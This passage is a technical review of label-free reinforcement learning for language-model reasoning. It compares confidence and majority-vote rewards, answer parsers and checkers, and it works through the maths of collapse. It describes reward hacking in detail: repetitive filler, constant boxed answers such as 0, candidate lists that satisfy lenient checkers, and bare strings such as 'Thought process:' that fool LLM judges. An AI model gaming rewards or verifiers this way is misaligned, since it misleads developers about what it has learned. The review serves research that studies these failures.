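- Probability: r = Π_t p_t(y_t), the probability of the whole response.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced self-certainty. The divergence at one position is −ln V − (1/V) Σ_v ln p_t(v), which averages over the entire vocabulary, most of which the model would never choose at that point. A model can therefore raise its score by making unlikely tokens even less likely, without changing its preferred token. Self-certainty also has no upper limit, whereas entropy rewards can't rise above 0.

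### Why averages favour padding and products favour brevity

Suppose the model has only two options at each position, and it writes a ten-token answer, giving both options a probability of 0.5 every time. It could add 30 tokens of filler, each with a probability of 0.99, or it could stop after the first five tokens.

| Response | Token-level entropy reward | Average log-probability | Self-certainty | Probability |
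|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten uncertain tokens | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.00098 |
| The same ten, plus 30 of filler | −0.22 | −0.18 | 1.21 | 0.00072 |
| Only the first five | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.031 |

The filler improves all three averages, although the model's uncertainty about its answer hasn't changed. It lowers the probability of the whole response, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number no greater than 1. If the reward is the probability of the whole response, the best strategy is to stop early, because halving the answer multiplies its score by 32.

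Under an averaged reward, GRPO therefore favours a padded rollout over an unpadded one and reinforces the filler along with the rest of the rollout. Repetition is especially easy filler to produce because a phrase usually becomes more predictable each time the model repeats it.

### Five rewards on the same model

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO questions with each of these four rewards and with majority voting. They used 64 questions per step, eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty, and tuned the other settings separately for each reward. Responses could be up to 7,168 tokens long, which left plenty of room for padding.

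| Reward | How it combines scores | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | Average over tokens | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average over tokens | Repetitive text |
| Probability | Product over tokens | Very short answers |
| Self-certainty | Average over tokens | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | One score for the extracted answer | Slow decline |

The first three results match the arithmetic. He and colleagues suggest that adjusting for length, such as by using the average log-probability, would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But the average log-probability is the trajectory-level entropy reward, which led to repetition in the same experiment, so using it would replace the short-answer exploit with repetition.

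The slow decline under self-certainty is harder to explain, because self-certainty is also an average that padding raises. He and colleagues think the decline is slow because moving away from a uniform distribution is a less aggressive target than maximising probability directly. The model also seems to have learned less under self-certainty. When they varied the number of rollouts, its performance neither collapsed nor improved much. Under the other three confidence rewards, using 16 or more rollouts per question brought the collapse sooner. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, delayed the collapse considerably, but a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

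The comparison shows accuracy only as curves, without exact numbers. *Co-rewarding* reports numbers for three of the five rewards, including results for the same 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH and a larger model trained on the English DAPO questions. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH, and on GSM8K.

| Training reward | 1.7B model, MATH500 | 1.7B model, GSM8K | 4B model, MATH500 | 4B model, GSM8K |
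|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.0 | 19.6 | 71.2 | 26.2 |
| Answer key | 69.6 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| Self-certainty | 58.2 | 40.3 | 68.4 | 44.8 |
| Entropy | 63.6 | 71.8 | 76.6 | 82.8 |
| Majority vote | 65.2 | 81.6 | 73.4 | 64.1 |

Self-certainty comes last among the trained models in every column, and on MATH500 it left the 4B model worse than before training. This is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' finding that it was one of the two slowest to decline. The settings may explain the difference. *Co-rewarding* used the same settings for every baseline, with a learning rate three times He and colleagues' default, which would have hurt a reward that needed smaller updates. A single score per run also gives little information about when a model peaked or how far it fell afterwards. Together, the two papers support the claim that all of these rewards can fail, but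 not a fixed ranking of how quickly they do.

How a developer applies the reward also matters. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tried maximising self-certainty directly, by following its gradient. Accuracy rose at first, then the model collapsed. Training was stable when self-certainty was used only to weight some rollouts above others, as in GRPO. This is probably because direct maximisation can sharpen the distribution at every position, whatever the text says, while weighting can only favour some of the rollouts the model has already produced. But *Co-rewarding* also used GRPO, and its self-certainty runs still collapsed.

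*Know When to Explore* (2025), which uses certainty alongside a program that checks answers, also found the certainty signal prone to reward hacking. It rescaled the scores within each group of rollouts to between 0 and 1 so that extreme log-probabilities couldn't produce extreme rewards. This limits how much a padded rollout can gain, but the most certain rollout in the group still gets the highest certainty score.

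### Does low entropy itself damage reasoning?

Padding might not be the only cause. He and colleagues cite another group's explanation that early gains come from learning the right output format and later losses from suppressing high-entropy transitional words. These words open a new step or a change of direction, and they are hard to predict because the text could continue in many ways. A reward for predictable text would discourage them even if the response stayed the same length.

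He and colleagues accept that entropy falls during training but doubt that it decides the outcome. In their majority-vote runs, base models started with higher entropy than versions trained on worked solutions, but they performed worse and collapsed sooner. If high entropy protected reasoning, the base models should have done better. The comparison doesn't rule out the entropy explanation for confidence rewards, since it used votes and the models differed in much more than entropy.

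### "Understanding math" and a fraction that never ends

*Co-rewarding* includes responses to the continued-fraction question from models trained with self-certainty and with entropy. The majority-vote model solved this same question but then boxed 0 as its final answer.

The self-certainty model's printed response to the fraction problem contains no calculation or answer. It describes the problem as "about understanding how to solve math problems", followed by headings such as "Understanding Math Problems", "Understanding Mathematical Concepts" and "Understanding Mathematical Operations". Under each heading is a statement that understanding the previous topic will help the model understand the next.

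The entropy model begins well. It simplifies the expression layer by layer and reaches 109/33 in its third step, which leaves only 109 + 33 to work out. Its fourth step has the same title as the two before it, "Simplify the next fraction", and adds a layer that wasn't in the question:

3 + 1/(109/33) = 3 + 33/109 = 360/109

The next two steps give 1189/360 and 3927/1189. These are correct values for longer and longer continued fractions, which the problem does not require. The response continues this way until it reaches the length limit and never gives m + n.

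This filler is subtler than a repeated word. Every step has the same title and layout as the last, so nearly all of its tokens are easy to predict, and the little arithmetic that changes is correct. A reader checking the steps one at a time would find nothing wrong with most of them.

The same paper shows both models repeating themselves on the CRUX question about deleting plus signs, which the majority-vote model answered coherently. The self-certainty model lists three steps for solving the problem, then repeats them as comments in a block of code and again in another block. The entropy model correctly splits the string into letters, then writes the opening line of the program's loop over and over.

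These examples don't show how common the failure is. On the full CRUX benchmark, the 8B model scored 54.8% before training. After training on DAPO questions, it scored 60.8% with self-certainty, 62.0% with entropy and 61.6% with majority voting. With scores this high, most responses can't have been endless loops, at least at the checkpoints the paper tested. Majority voting also had no clear advantage over the other two rewards overall.

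### A score on every token or on the answer alone

The exploits differ because the rewards depend on different parts of the response. Suppose a 1,000-token response has an average log-probability of −0.3. Increasing the boxed symbol's probability from 0.5 to 1 raises the average by about 0.0007. Adding another 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, raises it by about 0.145, roughly 200 times as much. Always giving the same answer would therefore increase measured confidence slightly, but changing the rest of the text can increase it far more.

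Padding doesn't increase the reward under a vote, and a rollout can lose its reward if padding pushes the boxed answer past the length limit. A confidence reward doesn't require a boxed answer, so the endless fraction can score highly without one.

This also helps explain why repetition appeared in both mathematics and the code task, since a tendency to write predictable text doesn't depend on how the answer is requested.

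The distinction depends on which tokens the reward covers, not on whether it measures confidence or agreement. Probability disparity, one reward in He and colleagues' survey, measures confidence only within the final answer, using the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position. A model that always answered 0 with near certainty would get close to the maximum reward, as it would under a vote. Their five-way comparison didn't include probability disparity, so it offers no evidence on whether training would produce such a model.

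### Counting meanings instead of strings

Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO) is named like a confidence reward but works much more like a vote. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, designed it to handle questions with free-form answers, where two correct responses may share hardly any words. EMPO samples G responses to a question and clusters them by meaning, grouping two responses together if each implies the other. Simple text-matching rules do the grouping for mathematics, and a small language model can do it for other subjects.

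Each response then earns the share of responses in its cluster:

r_i = |c| / G

Here |c| is the number of responses in the cluster that contains response i. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the clusters' shares of the responses, and it is 0 when every response means the same thing. The reward doesn't use individual token probabilities, so adding predictable filler doesn't raise it unless the filler changes which cluster a response falls into.

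In practice, EMPO can be very close to majority voting. In the example of eight rollouts about the edges of a cube, where five answered 12 and one each answered 6, 8 and 24, EMPO gives a reward of 5/8 to each 12 and 1/8 to each of the others. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are +0.77 for each 12 and −1.29 for each of the others, exactly as under a majority vote.

The two methods separate when the minority answers have different amounts of support. Suppose four rollouts say 12, three say 6 and one says 8:

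| Answer | Advantage under majority vote | Advantage under EMPO |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (four rollouts) | +1.00 | +0.77 |
| 6 (three rollouts) | −1.00 | −0.26 |
| 8 (one rollout) | −1.00 | −2.32 |

EMPO penalizes the second most common answer much less, which is useful if that answer is right. It gives a larger penalty to an answer that appears only once, so it would discourage a lone correct rollout more.

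Unlike comparing strings, grouping by meaning can also count 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. But it still leaves an incentive to give the same answer to every question, because eight boxed zeros form a single cluster and each earns the maximum reward of 1.

Zhang and colleagues warn that optimising this objective "may permit trivial solutions", in which a model overfits to confident but wrong predictions from the most frequent clusters without reasoning carefully. They therefore exclude questions whose semantic entropy is very high or very low. The warning is hypothetical, and in their main results, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

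For free-form questions, the equivalent of a boxed 0 might be a stock reply vague enough to fit almost anything, such as "it depends on the circumstances." The wording could vary between rollouts as long as the clustering model still grouped the replies as having the same meaning. This would make the exploit harder to spot than a repeated symbol, although it is a prediction and not a documented case.

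### Only zeros and ones

The constant answers reported so far are all 0 or 1. The answer was 0 in *Co-rewarding* and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, and 1 in Shafayat and colleagues' run. There appears to be no published run in which a model filled the answer box with another frequent symbol, such as a question mark or a single letter, or in which a confidence reward produced a constant boxed answer.

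Three cases are too few to show that other symbols are unlikely. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a model might learn to repeat a letter more easily than a number.

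## What the answer parser reads and what it ignores

Any parser can read a boxed 0 or 1, but other rollouts contain two boxes, no box, or a correct value in unusual notation. The parser's rules determine what each rollout contributes to the vote, and training favours outputs that those rules accept.

### Which part of the response counts

The parser in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the last boxed answer, so a model can box a result and then box a correction. *RoiRL* (2025), a majority-vote training method, uses the first, so later corrections don't count and a model could box 0 first and write anything afterwards. Using the last box is better for reasoning because the working comes before the answer and can affect it. But neither rule discourages a constant answer, which a model can put first or last.

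Some parsers take the last number in the text when they find no boxed answer. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes an evaluation where this went wrong. A Qwen3 model used all 512 of its allowed tokens on reasoning before it reached the box, and the parser took an intermediate number, which made the model look broken. With thinking mode off, a limit of 2,048 tokens and a parser that read only boxes, the model scored 90.5%, against 89.5% before training. Three settings changed at once, so the parser's share of the error is unknown.

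Under a vote, this fallback would also count unfinished rollouts. Two rollouts that run out of tokens may well end on the same number because both copy numbers from the question, and that match would be counted as agreement.

The effect is probably largest early in training. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) compared a strict parser with one that could fall back on the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the response. The choice of parser mostly changed the score of the untrained model, which often ran out of space before giving a final answer. The trained models used the required format, and their scores barely changed.

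### When two answers count as the same

Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair die shows an even number, and the policy writes ten rollouts. Three box 1/2, two box 0.5 and four box 0. The tenth runs out of tokens after writing "3 of the 6", before it boxes an answer. It stays in the group and gets a reward of 0 unless it matches the winning answer.

| Parser rule | Votes | Winner | Advantage of each correct rollout |
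|---|---|---|---|
| Read the box, compare strings | 0: four; 1/2: three; 0.5: two | 0 | −0.82 |
| Read the box, compare values | one half: five; 0: four | one half | +1.00 |
| Take the last number in the text | 0: four; 2: three; 0.5: two; 6: one | 0 | −0.82 |

Half of the rollouts are correct, but comparing strings splits their votes, so 0 gets the most votes. Each rollout that answered 0 then gets an advantage of +1.22, and training discourages all five correct rollouts. Comparing values combines the correct votes and reverses the result. In the last row, the parser reads 1/2 as 2, so comparing values afterwards would not recover the correct answer.

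The repair works here only because more rollouts reached the correct answer than any other. If one of the rollouts that boxed 1/2 had boxed 0 instead, 0 would win by five votes to four even if the parser compared values.

String comparison also gives short whole numbers an advantage. 0 can be written in essentially one way, while one half can be written as 1/2, 0.5, 50% or several LaTeX expressions. The disadvantage may fade if one spelling of the correct answer wins the vote, because training then makes that spelling more common, but if 0 wins first, training discourages every spelling of the correct answer.

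Checkers differ widely in which answers they treat as the same. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran them through four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one widely used configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a trailing full stop could be enough to cause a rejection. Xin compared each rewrite with a reference answer, but the same code would split votes between equivalent answers if it compared rollouts with one another.

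Looser comparison can accept wrong answers. One of the four checkers accepts numbers within a relative tolerance of 0.0001, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more. In a vote, such a tolerance also wouldn't produce well-defined groups. It would match 10,000 with 10,001 and 10,001 with 10,002, but not 10,000 with 10,002, so the winner could depend on the order in which answers are compared.

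When answers tie for the most votes, *RoiRL* picks one of them at random, while *SeRL* (2025), another majority-vote method, picks the shortest to discourage verbosity. If 142 and 0 tie, *SeRL* picks 0. This bias is small, but it favours the kind of answer that models have repeated in documented collapses.

### When most rollouts have no answer

One missing answer made little difference to the die question, but missing answers can be common. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) found no extractable answer in 0.2% of responses from one model and 68% from another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Asking for a boxed answer cut the rate from 41.1% to 6.5% for a fine-tuned 8B model on GSM8K, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still gave no extractable answer about 44% of the time when asked for one. At 68%, only about ten of 32 rollouts would count in the vote, and four matching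 answers could easily set the target for all 32.

Take an extreme case where eight of ten rollouts have no box and the other two box 0.

| Treatment of a missing answer | Pseudo-label | Advantage of each 0 | Advantage of each rollout without a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote, reward of 0 | 0 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| No vote, no part in the update | 0 | 0 | (none) |
| A vote for "no answer" | "no answer" | −2.00 | +0.50 |

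The first treatment, which Self-Rewarded Training uses, lets two rollouts set the pseudo-label here and then pushes the policy strongly towards them. The program also reports perfect agreement if it compares only readable answers. The second treatment avoids the push only because the two readable rollouts happen to agree. The third rewards the model for not answering. In *PaceReasoner* (2026), if no rollout has a readable answer, there is no pseudo-label and the agreement reward is 0.

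Dropping rollouts also biases the vote when some answers are easier to finish than others. Suppose 10 of 100 rollouts box 0 immediately and the other 90 work through the problem. If only 18 of those 90 finish, and half of those 18 are right, the correct answer gets 9 votes and 0 gets 10. If all 90 had finished with the same accuracy, the correct answer would have beaten 0 by 45 votes to 10.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives no vote to responses whose boxed answer can't be extracted, but keeps them in the sample because dropping them could change the distribution of answers. In its tests, extraction failed for only 0.25% of the initial responses, so the choice would have mattered little there. If extraction fails often, a developer could require the leading answer to reach a minimum share of all rollouts, including unreadable ones. A minimum of one half would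 have excluded the question with two zeros, but it wouldn't exclude a question where all ten rollouts boxed 0.

### Mistaking a change of format for learning

The parser also matters in evaluation. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from models moving their answers to the place the parser reads. The models had trained on mathematics with answer keys, and Lyu tested them on multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge.

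Multiple-choice answers are hard to extract because a letter can be part of ordinary text. Lyu's extractor therefore accepts a letter only where the response explicitly states an answer, such as inside a box or after "the answer is". It ignores a letter directly followed by another letter, so "the answer is Because" doesn't count as B. With ten options labelled A to J, a looser parser might mistake the pronoun "I" for an answer.

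Lyu generated responses from base models and the models trained from them, using two prompts and up to 500 questions per benchmark. Lyu then scored the same responses with extractors copied from public code and with a new extractor that treats boxed and stated answers alike. Across four pairs of 7B models, the average gain was 22.5 percentage points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's. In the pooled results, 82% of the gain measured by the public extractors was a change of format.

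The base models mostly stated their answers in sentences, while the trained models more often used boxes. The effect of the extractor is clearest for one pair, Qwen2.5-7B and its trained successor, on 500 ARC-Challenge questions:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Apparent gain from training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code, Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box only | +30.6 |
| Lyu's extractor | Box or stated answer | +9.8 |
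| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line reading "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

Every row uses the same responses. Even the 9.8 is probably too high, because Lyu's extractor missed some answers that the base model had written on their own line.

The 82% figure holds up under several checks. It was 77% when language models judged a sample of the responses without seeing the answer key, 79% when the prompt itself asked for a box, and 75% when the analysis pooled every comparison with a non-zero gain instead of only those with a clearly positive one. But the share was much lower in some other settings. A different prompt gave 31% for one pair on MMLU, and a 32B pair trained with another method had a format share of 2.1%. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers don't use them for, so the result doesn't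 show that 82% of any published gain is spurious.

Voting also rewards boxed answers that the parser can read, so early gains under a consensus reward could have the same cause. This is less likely on mathematics tests, where Lyu found that base and trained models both boxed at least 96% of their readable answers. But that percentage excludes responses with no readable answer. Lyu cites an experiment in which rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B just for producing a box raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, about half the gain from true labels. Some of that improvement may have come from the model learning to finish its responses. A developer who has stored responses from before and after training can check for this by scoring both sets with a second extractor.

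### What a strict box fixes

Verma recommends asking for the final answer in a box, not guessing when the box is missing or malformed, and comparing answers by value. The accompanying code is stricter than most parsers because it returns an answer only if the response contains exactly one box. Verma argues that requiring the agreed format prevents a model from using "answer-shaped noise" to exploit a parser's guesses.

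Following the advice fixes several of the faults above. A stray 6 in an unfinished rollout no longer counts as a vote, and the parser doesn't have to choose between the first and last box. However, a model that boxes a wrong answer and then corrects itself gets no credit. This is probably acceptable in training if the prompt asks for a single box, since the model can learn to correct itself before boxing an answer.

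Verma's claim about noise is largely right when there is an answer key, because a valid box must also contain the right value to earn reward. It is wrong under a vote, because a constant answer can appear in exactly one well-formed box, as the boxed 1 after "espionage" did. Comparing answers by value doesn't help, because every copy of a constant answer has the same value.

Strict parsing can even make it easier for a constant to win on hard questions. Suppose again that a model boxes 1 in a share h of its rollouts, and that the leading ordinary answer has a share s of the other readable answers. If only a share q of the ordinary rollouts pass the parser, while every boxed 1 does, the constant wins when

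h > qs / (1 + qs)

For the hard question with s = 4/32, the threshold drops from about 11% to about 6% if half of the ordinary rollouts run out of tokens or use two boxes. This is a reason to allow enough tokens and state the format clearly, but not to guess at missing answers, which would add noise to the vote.

Verma also warns against a separate reward for good formatting. A model that can't yet solve the problems can get the full formatting reward while its accuracy stays near zero. Verma's remedy is to reward formatting only when the answer is correct. With majority voting, the answer would only have to match the majority, and a model that gives the same answer every time meets that condition.

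### Exploits that work even with an answer key

Even with an answer key, a model can exploit a checker that accepts responses that don't match the key. It can earn the reward with a list that contains the right answer, or with a string that causes the checker to accept it.

Under lenient matching, a model can earn reward by listing several possible answers. *Supersede* (2026), which trains agents to keep track of facts that change, accepts an answer if the reference value appears anywhere in it. It also penalises answers that contain a known outdated value, which discourages listing the old and new values together. *GRASP* (2026), which trains models to search for information, guards against a related trick by capping the answer reward at 0.25 when a response contains more than ten answer tags. A model could still list a few candidates without triggering the cap.

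The incentive doesn't always lead to listing. In *SanSi* (2026), the average length of a model's answers grew from 2.6 words to between 3.6 and 5.5, depending on the reward, but the grader marked at most 0.7% of the answers as hedged. Many of the extra words were harmless details, such as the year of a film. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, describes a case where a similar shortcut did emerge. Models had to infer a logical rule, but the checker tested only whether they labelled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

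Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that more than 99% of the final answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but that the checkers rejected 14% of correct responses on average. A language model used as a checker is better at recognising unusual notation but easier to fool.

| Wrong answer submitted | Checker | Share accepted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
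| Wrong answers on MATH-500 | Fixed rules | 0% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Wrong answers on MATH-500 | Language model | 33.6% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Off by one, reference of 10,000 or more | Rules with a relative tolerance | 100% | Xin |
| A symbol such as "{" | Fine-tuned 1.5B verifier | 29.5% | Huang and colleagues |
| A symbol such as "{" | xVerify-3B | 0.2% | Huang and colleagues |

The rate alone doesn't show how dangerous an error is, because some errors are harder to exploit than others. The parser accepts every answer that is off by one, but a model usually has to solve most of the problem to get that close to a large number, whereas it needs no mathematics to output a symbol that works on 29.5% of questions.

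Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered such strings when a training run collapsed into responses of fewer than 30 tokens. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the question and the reference answer but still accepted openers like "Solution" and "Thought process:" with nothing after them. In later tests on questions from many subjects, it accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, compared with 73% for Llama-3-70B, 28.9% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4.

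Huang and colleagues saw a similar failure with a verifier whose accuracy on a fixed set of responses had improved after fine-tuning. Around 450 iterations into training a model with this verifier, the reward surged while GPT-4o's independent assessment of the model's answers fell. The model had learned to write a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. Training with xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, showed no such gap.

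Zhao and colleagues trained new judges on 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong answers, which largely closed the loophole they had found. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten test strings. Gupta and Joshi point out that no one has tested this defence in reinforcement learning, where the policy would have thousands of steps to find a different string that the new judges accept.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. In one controlled experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. A model rewarded by a vote can reproduce a constant answer just as easily, but in that case the checker makes no error.

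### Repairing the parser or supplying the truth

| Fault | Would a better parser or checker fix it? | Would ground truth alone fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 0.5 count as different answers | Yes | No |
| A number from unfinished working counts as the answer | Yes | Partly, since most such numbers are wrong |
| A few readable rollouts set the target | Partly, with a minimum share of votes | Yes |
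| A list earns the reward because it contains the answer | Yes | No |
| A judge accepts "Solution" | Yes, at least for known strings | No |
| Every box holds the same valid answer | No | Yes |

If the parser rejected 0 to handle the last row, the policy could settle on 1 instead. Checking that the answer is of the right kind, such as a positive mass for the question about sucrose, would rule out 0 grams but not 1 gram. On multiple-choice questions, this check would not stop the policy from always answering A, because A is a valid choice for all of them. Each extra check uses some knowledge of the question to exclude wrong answers, and a parser would need the correct answer to exclude them all.

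## Why agreement cannot tell a right answer from a shared wrong one

A parser doesn't have the correct answer, and the vote can't supply it, because the vote depends only on which rollouts gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

### Swapping the answers

Of the eight rollouts about the edges of a cube, five answered 12 and the others answered 6, 8 and 24. If every answer were 1 higher, the boxed answers would be five 13s, a 7, a 9 and a 25. The same five rollouts would win the vote and earn a reward of 1, and every advantage would stay the same, even though all eight answers would be wrong.

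The same thing happens under any one-to-one rule f, meaning a rule that never turns two different answers into the same one. The new answer f(a) gets exactly the votes that a had, so the winner changes from â to f(â), and for every rollout y

1[f(answer(y)) = f(â)] = 1[answer(y) = â],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The rule can even differ from question to question. EMPO's reward doesn't change either, because the clusters keep their sizes. The only exceptions are details that depend on how an answer is written, such as *SeRL*'s preference for the shortest answer in a tie.

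Under a consensus-based reward, a model that solves every problem correctly but then adds 1 to each answer earns the same reward as a model that reports the correct answers. Grading against an answer key would give the first model an average reward of 0 and the second an average reward of 1.

In practice the honest model is far more likely, because pre-training has made the model more likely to write 12 than 13 after counting the edges of a cube. The vote is informative only because of the answers the model already tends to give. Suppose a developer tests a model on labelled questions and finds that answers with at least 28 of 32 votes are right 95% of the time. That figure is useful for similar questions, but it comes from the labels, and it describes the model as it was before any further training.

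*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related argument using the data processing inequality from information theory. Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so a reward computed from the rollouts cannot contain more information about correctness than the rollouts do. This limit is true but weak, because the text of a rollout already settles whether it is right, at least for a reader who knows the answer to the question. The inequality therefore holds whether the vote is perfect or useless.

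If the vote always picks the correct answer, its reward matches the true reward on every rollout and loses no information about correctness. The paper therefore goes too far in arguing that the vote always loses some of this information unless all the rollouts are right or all are wrong.

### More rollouts make a wrong majority more certain

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a vote can be wrong: the model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour some other answer. Collecting more votes helps only with the second.

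They work this out for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a vote among m rollouts picks the less probable answer. The chance that the vote is wrong is

U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

This equals V when the model leans towards the right answer and 1 − V when it leans towards the wrong one. If each rollout is right with probability ρ, then V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as m grows. The error therefore shrinks towards 0 on some questions and grows towards 1 on others:

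| Rollouts in the vote | Chance of a wrong vote if 60% of rollouts are right | Chance of a wrong vote if 40% of rollouts are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 33 | 12% | 88% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

The two kinds of question also produce the same vote splits equally often. Swapping the two answers turns one kind into the other, so a developer who sees only the vote counts cannot tell them apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong but decisive majority "may still appear highly reliable" and that identifying it generally requires outside supervision. With more than two possible answers, a wrong answer can win with less than half of the votes.

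### How many policies earn the maximum

A constant answer earns the maximum reward, but so does any policy that always gives the same answer to the same question.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are 1,000^1,000, or 10^3,000, ways to choose one answer for each question. Only one of these is right on every question, and 1,000 of them give the same answer to every question, but all of them earn the maximum reward.

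### The sharpening update

He and colleagues derive the reward's effect on a single question, starting from the expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight b.

1. For a fixed reward r(y), the best policy has a known form. It multiplies the reference probability of each response y by e^(r(y)/b), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. The best policy therefore multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/b) and leaves the others alone before rescaling.
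3. Let p be the total probability of the responses that end in the majority answer. After the ideal update it becomes

p′ = p e^(1/b) / (p e^(1/b) + 1 − p).

Each ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/b). With b = 1, an answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93 over three updates. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a wrong majority grows as fast as a right one. He et al. call this sharpening, because it concentrates the model's probability on the answer that was already most likely.

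With the much smaller weight of 0.001, the multiplier would be e^1,000, and one ideal update would make the majority answer practically certain. In actual training, a gradient step makes only part of this change. He et al. trained separately on four MATH-500 problems, using 1,024 rollouts per step. On one problem, the leading answer's share of rollouts rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth.

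They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using an entropy reward instead of a vote. They tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks its most probable next token. That answer switched between right and wrong on only three of the 25 problems. On the other 22, training just made the model more confident in the answer it would have given anyway.

### Does the theorem give a geometric rate?

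The theorem in He and colleagues' paper applies this kind of update repeatedly. It makes two assumptions:

- The majority answer never changes.
- Its probability p rises at every step.

Each step multiplies the gap 1 − p by e^(−1/b), so p converges geometrically to 1. The policy ends up as the reference policy restricted to responses that give the first majority answer.

These assumptions are not enough. The sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on rises at every step but never passes 0.5.

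The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each step covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the ideal update. Write A for e^(1/b) and g for the gap 1 − p. A step that covers exactly the fraction η changes the gap to

g′ = g × [1 − η(A − 1)p / (1 + (A − 1)p)].

The number in square brackets gets smaller as p rises, so it is largest at the starting value, p₀. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 − η(A − 1)p₀ / (1 + (A − 1)p₀), which is less than 1, so the gap shrinks geometrically. The printed proof mistakenly uses the bracket's value at p = 1 as the upper bound, but that is its smallest value. Using p₀ instead repairs the argument.

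The specific rate e^(−1/b) applies only when every step reaches the ideal update, and even then only in the limit. In the example with b = 1, the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and then 0.07. The multipliers for these steps are 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, which approach e^(−1), or 0.37. If each step covered only a tenth of the distance to the ideal update, the multiplier would approach 0.94.

The derivation also measures the KL divergence from the current policy, so the reference moves at every step. Many training runs instead measure it from the model as it was before training. With that fixed reference and b = 1, an answer starting at probability 0.40 would settle at 0.64. With b = 0.001, it would settle at effectively 1.

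The assumption that the majority answer stays the same during training is the hardest to justify. He et al. found that it never changed in their tests on four problems, but those tests used 1,024 rollouts per question, while their ordinary training runs used eight. An answer with a probability of 12.7% is missing from about a third of groups of eight. When answers are that scattered, chance partly determines which ones win the first few votes, and training may reinforce an answer that wasn't initially the model's most likely one.

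### The CoVo proposition

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result more briefly in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. They introduce CoVo, a reward based on whether a response's intermediate steps point towards its final answer. To motivate it, they note that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem, and state a proposition about "model collapse".

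Let y* be the policy's most probable answer to a question. The proposition states that gradient ascent on the majority-vote reward makes the probability of y* converge to 1, and that reward hacking follows if y* is wrong. The proof has three steps:

1. A small gradient step changes the log-probability of y* by a sum with one term for each possible answer.
2. Only y* earns a reward, so every other term is zero, and the term for y* can't be negative.
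3. The log-probability of y* therefore keeps rising, and it can't go above 0, so it converges to 0, which corresponds to a probability of 1.

The proof leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that the most probable answer wins every sampled vote. Its last step is also incomplete, because a quantity that rises and has an upper limit must converge, but it could converge to something below that limit. A rise at every step wasn't enough for the other theorem for the same reason.

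A lemma elsewhere in the same appendix can fill this gap. It describes a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable score for each answer to each question. If y* has probability p and always wins the vote, the lemma gives

dp/dt = p²[(1 − p)² + S],

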